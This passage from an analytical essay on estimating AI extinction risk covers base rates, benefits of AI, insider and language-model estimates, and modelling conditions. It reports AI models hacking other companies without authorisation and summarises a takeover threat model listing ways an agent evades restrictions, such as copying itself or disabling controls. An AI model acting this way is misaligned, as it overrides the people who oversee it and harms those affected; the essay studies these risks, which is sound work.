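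The short record limits what we can learn about recent hazards much more than any bias does. Even if the risk of extinction were 1% a year, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving six years. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence, and Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by Gordon Woo to count them along with the events that did happen. If asteroids of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of striking each year, there would be a 67% chance of no strike in a century, but several might pass close by and reveal the danger. It is harder to judge how close a nuclear false alarm came to causing a war.

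### A cause with no past deaths

Loss of control over AI has never killed a large number of people, so its historical base rate is zero, and multiplying zero by any amplification factor gives zero. A model built only from past wars, famines and epidemics therefore leaves out this risk, and a low result from it is no evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose a model of this kind puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%. That could be the correct total if loss of control poses no danger, but if loss of control adds an independent 10% risk, the correct total is about 10.1% and the model still gives 0.1%. Averaging over several models, as in the comparison of Clare's and Grilo's estimates for war, doesn't correct this error if they all leave out the same cause.

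The omission doesn't show that the risk is high either, because the historical record would look the same if loss of control were impossible. Any estimate of that risk has to rest on other evidence, such as how AI systems behave, whether people can correct them, and what a system would need to do to kill everyone.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that existing fields already study the relevant dangers. If AI helps someone build a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible is for biologists to study, and if it is, people might eventually build one without AI. He concludes that societies should invest in public health and penalise anyone who makes such viruses, with or without AI.

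This is a good argument about physical feasibility, but it doesn't supply the missing base rate. The history of bioterrorism records how often people have tried to release pathogens, not how often an AI system beyond human control would try. Benthall treats AI's domination of humanity as a separate question. He suggests studying how groups of people have used technology to dominate others, what it costs to run AI agents, and how easily people could sabotage the agents' supplies of energy and components.

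One part of the argument, that AI systems could take harmful actions without authorisation, is now much harder to dismiss as speculation. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, a model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment in July 2026 hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had carried out hacks too.

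Incidents in which AI systems exceed their authority do not provide a base rate for extinction. If, hypothetically, ten occurred every year and one in 10,000 led to extinction, the risk over 75 years would be 7.2%. If one in ten million did, it would be 0.0075%. We might eventually learn from these incidents how often AI systems exceed their authority, but we can learn very little from them about how often this would end in mass death. Breaking into a computer network also doesn't show that a system could control weapons or keep its own power stations running.

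The number of known incidents depends on how carefully companies look for them and how much they disclose. An incident during a test of dangerous capabilities may be a poor guide to how the system behaves in ordinary use. Reported incidents could rise because systems are more dangerous, testing is more common or detection is better.

### Deaths that AI might prevent

AI could also prevent deaths, by helping researchers develop medicines, farmers grow more food or governments avoid wars. Most of the estimates discussed so far count only the added danger, so they can't show whether AI raises or lowers mortality overall. Steinhardt did weigh AI's possible benefits in arriving at his extra 10 percentage points, but he did not calculate those benefits separately.

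Beard and colleagues assume that most risk assessments describe "business as usual", in which people keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better policy. But they acknowledge that economic development could make global systems more fragile, so the assessments could instead understate it.

Even a small medical benefit from AI could be large compared with the expected deaths from extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented 1% of those deaths for 75 years, there would be 45 million fewer deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.56% chance of losing eight billion people.

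However, medicine only postpones deaths. If each of the 45 million people lived ten years longer, the gain would be 450 million years of life. If all eight billion people died and lost 40 years each, the loss would be about 320 billion years, so a 0.14% chance of extinction would cancel the gain. This calculation leaves out the better health people might have in the meantime, as well as everyone whose birth extinction would prevent.

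For the risk of extinction itself, AI's benefits have a ceiling, because it can't remove more risk than exists without it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, and about 0.4% from AI. Subtracting these medians leaves roughly 0.6% for other causes. Suppose that 0.6% is the risk in a world without AI:

| Share of other risks that AI removes | Remaining risk from other causes | Risk from AI | Total |
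|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Half | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Two-thirds | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| All | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

AI would make humanity safer overall only if it removed more than two-thirds of the other risks. By the experts' medians of 6% and 3%, it would have to remove all of them to leave the total risk unchanged. The real threshold could be lower, because the forecasters may already have assumed that AI would protect people from other dangers. In that case, the risk without AI would be higher than the subtraction gives.

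Mortality and extinction risk can also move in opposite directions. If AI cured many common diseases but slightly raised the chance that humans would lose control of it, most people alive today might live longer while humanity's survival became less certain. A single figure for AI's net effect would not show both changes.

### Estimates from insiders and language models

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Hubinger later called the risk from current models "low" and said he was concerned about superintelligence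 created by AI systems that improve themselves.

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. This is far higher than the estimates calculated from past violence:

| Source | Outcome | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 1% |
| Clare | War causes extinction | 0.0124% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Bioterrorism causes extinction | 0.00014% |

Hubinger's figure is at least 80 times Clare's and 7,000 times the one for bioterrorism. The figures are compatible because Hubinger is worried about a future technology with no historical death toll, and the other two estimates exclude that danger. His figure is also a personal judgement, with no published calculation that others could check.

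People who build AI may know about unpublished results and weaknesses in their safety work, but they also choose to work in this field, talk to one another and have financial interests in it. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing before the companies list their shares. Coxon, by contrast, says many executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. We can't tell from either motive whether 10% is too high or too low.

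Other prominent figures disagree widely. According to Axios, Elon Musk has put the probability of doom at about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Beard and colleagues warn that overconfidence is a particular problem when people have their names attached to a figure. A few hours of training can help people judge their own uncertainty, but few people who publish such estimates report having had any.

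Kauk (November 2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction or disempowerment used in the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and compared the answers with those of the AI researchers in the survey.

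| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Giving them more time to reason barely changed the estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million tokens (units of input text) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models gave similar estimates to older ones but agreed more closely with each other.

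Such close agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect training data, including published expert polls, and developers' training choices. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the 241 models were independent and unbiased, their average would be precise to within about 0.6 percentage points, but models trained on the same texts can make the same mistakes.

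Kauk adds that language models could make people think humans agree about the risk when they do not. If people repeated the models' figures in later surveys, the surveys and the models could come to agree without anyone learning more about the risk. Researchers could test how much the models depend on published figures by training some without them and comparing the answers.

### What an informative model would need

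Researchers can't directly test the hypothesis that AI will cause extinction. Even indirect experiments may require building more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the hypothesis is true. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) therefore ask what a theoretical model would need to be informative.

"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" examines a hypothesis called Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The argument for it has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an imperfect goal gives an AI agent reasons to change its environment, for example by taking resources. Third, enough change would kill everyone, since humans depend on that environment. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful agent would get around any restrictions.

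Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They derive conditions that any model must meet to be useful for evaluating this argument, and give examples that fail:

| Condition | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| The modellers tried to represent reality fairly accurately | Chess as a metaphor for a medieval war |
| Things people care about are not basic units of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
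| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference space made of fixed objects |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which only a boat can crash |
| The agent has a way around its restrictions | A model of Earth inside the game Minecraft |

An agent could get around restrictions by acting through people or institutions, copying itself, disabling restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploiting something its designers did not know about. A model must allow at least one of these four ways.

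For a rigorous theoretical result, experts would also have to find strategies for the agent and prove that they are near-optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated and the proof harder. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction from AI might therefore be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

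The estimates based on past disasters do not meet several of these conditions. A curve fitted to deaths in war includes extinction as a possible outcome but has no agent that could get around a restriction. In Payne's nuclear games, AI players chose from a fixed list of actions, so they could not take apart the weapons or rewrite the rules. The cascading-risk study did not count deaths, so none of its outcomes represented extinction. These models are still useful for studying wars, crises or economic damage, which is what their designers built them for.

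Kovarik and colleagues offer two reasons for optimism. The hypothesis assumes arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may not be achievable. Researchers may also be able to split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. For example, they could test whether agents evade restrictions inside a closed computer network without modelling all of human society. It would be difficult to show that the results still applied to much more capable systems outside that network.

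### How the methods compare

Every source on AI in Beard and colleagues' review of methods for quantifying existential hazards relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They rated each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Millett and Snyder-Beattie on bioterrorism |
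| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | None on existential risk when the review appeared |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | Climate models |
| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Hubinger's 10% |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | The 2026 Delphi study |

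A Bayesian network represents causes as linked variables and assigns probabilities to the links. It can model hazards that affect one another, which the formula in the first section can't easily do, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. The ratings are also informal judgements. They help explain why simple extrapolations and personal estimates, which are the easiest to produce, are so common.

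Beard and colleagues recommended more structured elicitation, the kind the 2026 Delphi study later used for AI risks. The framing of a question also affects the answers. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He then asked them to imagine what properties such a disease would need, and only one still considered it impossible.

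Publishing an estimate can change the risk it describes. If governments respond to a high estimate by restricting dangerous AI systems and no catastrophe follows, it will be hard to tell whether the estimate was too high or the restrictions worked.
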